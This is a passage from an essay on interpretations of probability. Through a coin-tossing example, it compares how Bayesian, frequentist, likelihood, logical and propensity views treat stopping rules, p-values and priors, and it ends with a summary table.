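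The calculation that gave 0.96 has the same weakness. If someone keeps tossing an exactly fair coin until the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.96 that it favours heads, they are certain to succeed eventually, although it may take an enormous number of tosses. Berger and Wolpert answer that if we suspect a quantity might have some exact value, we should give that value a positive prior probability. The half-and-half prior does this. With this prior, if the coin is fair, the chance that the posterior probability of fairness ever falls to 0.05 is at most 1/19, however long the tossing goes on. This is Ville's result about betting, with the two hypotheses in place of the forecaster and the sceptic.

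Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, argues that such limits don't remove the problem, because an experiment can be unreliable without being certain to mislead. In his example, the proportion of white-eyed flies in a population is either 0.5 or 0.6. Someone catches and releases flies one at a time, stopping as soon as the results favour 0.6, or after seven flies. If the true proportion is 0.5, the results still favour 0.6 about 73% of the time. If the person always caught seven flies, this would happen only half the time. Fletcher thinks such a difference in reliability should affect how strongly the results support a hypothesis.

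A Bayesian can reply that the misleading support is usually weak. Half the time the first fly is white-eyed and the experiment stops. If the two proportions started out equally probable, this raises the probability that the proportion is 0.6 only from 0.50 to 0.55. The rule produces many small errors and fewer but larger corrections in the opposite direction. Fletcher's point about reliability remains true, but the Bayesian calculation already accounts for how weak the evidence from one fly is.

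Another argument for counting the plan is weaker. Suppose a person tosses a coin until heads first outnumber tails, and this takes 101 tosses. Phenomenal World presents the argument that taking so long suggests a bias towards tails, whereas the same sequence from a plan of 101 tosses suggests a slight bias towards heads. A fair coin would take at least 101 tosses only about 8% of the time. But the sequence itself shows that heads were never ahead until the last toss, whatever the plan was. If the tosses are independent, then under either plan a uniform prior gives a probability of 0.54 that the coin favours heads.

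If we want to know what these 20 tosses indicate about this coin, the case for ignoring the plan seems stronger. But anyone who ignores it has to supply a prior or settle for comparing particular values of θ. A frequentist who does neither has to judge the result by error rates, which depend on the plan.

### Propensity

On Popper's theory, the θ we are estimating is a property of the whole arrangement of the coin, the person tossing it and the surface it lands on. On a single-case theory, θ is also the strength of the coin's tendency to land heads on the twenty-first toss, if the arrangement stays the same.

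The propensity interpretation doesn't tell us how to estimate θ. A person who believes in propensities can put a prior on θ, as a degree of belief about a physical property, and use Bayes's theorem to get 0.96 or 0.44. Popper preferred to test hypotheses about propensities. Under his rule about reproducible effects, one series with a p-value of 0.058 or 0.032 would hardly be enough to reject fairness, and he would have wanted to see whether further series also gave too many heads.

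Mayo and Cox think that the statistical tests of Popper's day could have supplied the details his account lacked. They also note an important difference between him and Neyman. For Popper, a hypothesis that has survived its tests has only a good record, which gives no grounds for relying on it in future. Neyman wanted procedures that people could rely on. Two people can therefore use the same test of a propensity and disagree about what passing it justifies.

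The propensity theory does not settle the argument about stopping either. Tossing a coin 20 times and tossing it until the sixth tail are different experimental arrangements, each with its own propensities to produce long or short series. If the coin is fair, 0.032 is a propensity of the second arrangement. But θ, the propensity we want to know, is the same for each toss in both arrangements.

### How interpretation and method come apart

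The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates physical probabilities with frequentist methods and degrees of belief with Bayesian ones, but describes the match as far from exact. Hennig likewise treats choosing an interpretation and choosing a method as separate decisions. The coin example shows how physical probabilities can be combined with Bayesian methods, and degrees of belief with frequentist ones.

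A frequentist about probability can use Bayes's theorem if the coin comes from a known collection, as von Mises did with his urns. Suppose we draw it from a large box in which nine-tenths of the coins are fair and the rest land heads 70% of the time. If we repeatedly draw a coin, toss it 20 times and put it back, about 37% of the coins that give 14 heads will be biased. This proportion is a frequency, yet it doesn't depend on the stopping rule. It is the same under the sixth-tail plan for coins that give 14 heads before the sixth tail.

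A frequentist can also compare likelihoods, which requires neither a prior nor a p-value. Under either plan, a coin with θ = 0.7 is about 5.2 times as likely as a fair coin to produce our sequence. *To P or not to P* (2013) therefore traces the conflict with the likelihood principle to Neyman and Pearson's aim of controlling errors rather than to the idea that probabilities are frequencies.

A Keynesian who refuses to give θ a prior can still calculate the 0.058, as the logical probability of 14 or more heads given that a fair coin is tossed 20 times. The calculation is the same as the frequentist's, but the Keynesian takes the result to describe a relation between propositions rather than a share of repeated experiments.

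If we make the prior proportional to 1/θ, the posterior probability that the coin doesn't favour heads is exactly the p-value for the 20-toss plan, 0.058. A Bayesian with that prior interprets this number as a probability about this coin, while a frequentist interprets it as how often fair coins give at least 14 heads in 20 tosses.

| | Logical | Frequency | Propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may have a probability | Any proposition, relative to evidence | An outcome in a collective; a coin's bias only if the coin comes from a collection of coins | An outcome of a physical arrangement |
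| Where the number comes from | The evidence, together with a prior; there may be no number | The limit of a relative frequency, which we estimate from data | The physical arrangement, whose propensities we estimate from data |
| Whether single events count | Yes | No | Yes in single-case theories, no in long-run theories |
| Whether the stopping rule matters | Not for a posterior, unless the rule is evidence about θ or the prior depends on it; yes for a p-value | Yes for error probabilities; no for Bayes's theorem with a known collection, or for comparing likelihoods | Yes if we use error probabilities; usually no if we put a prior on θ |
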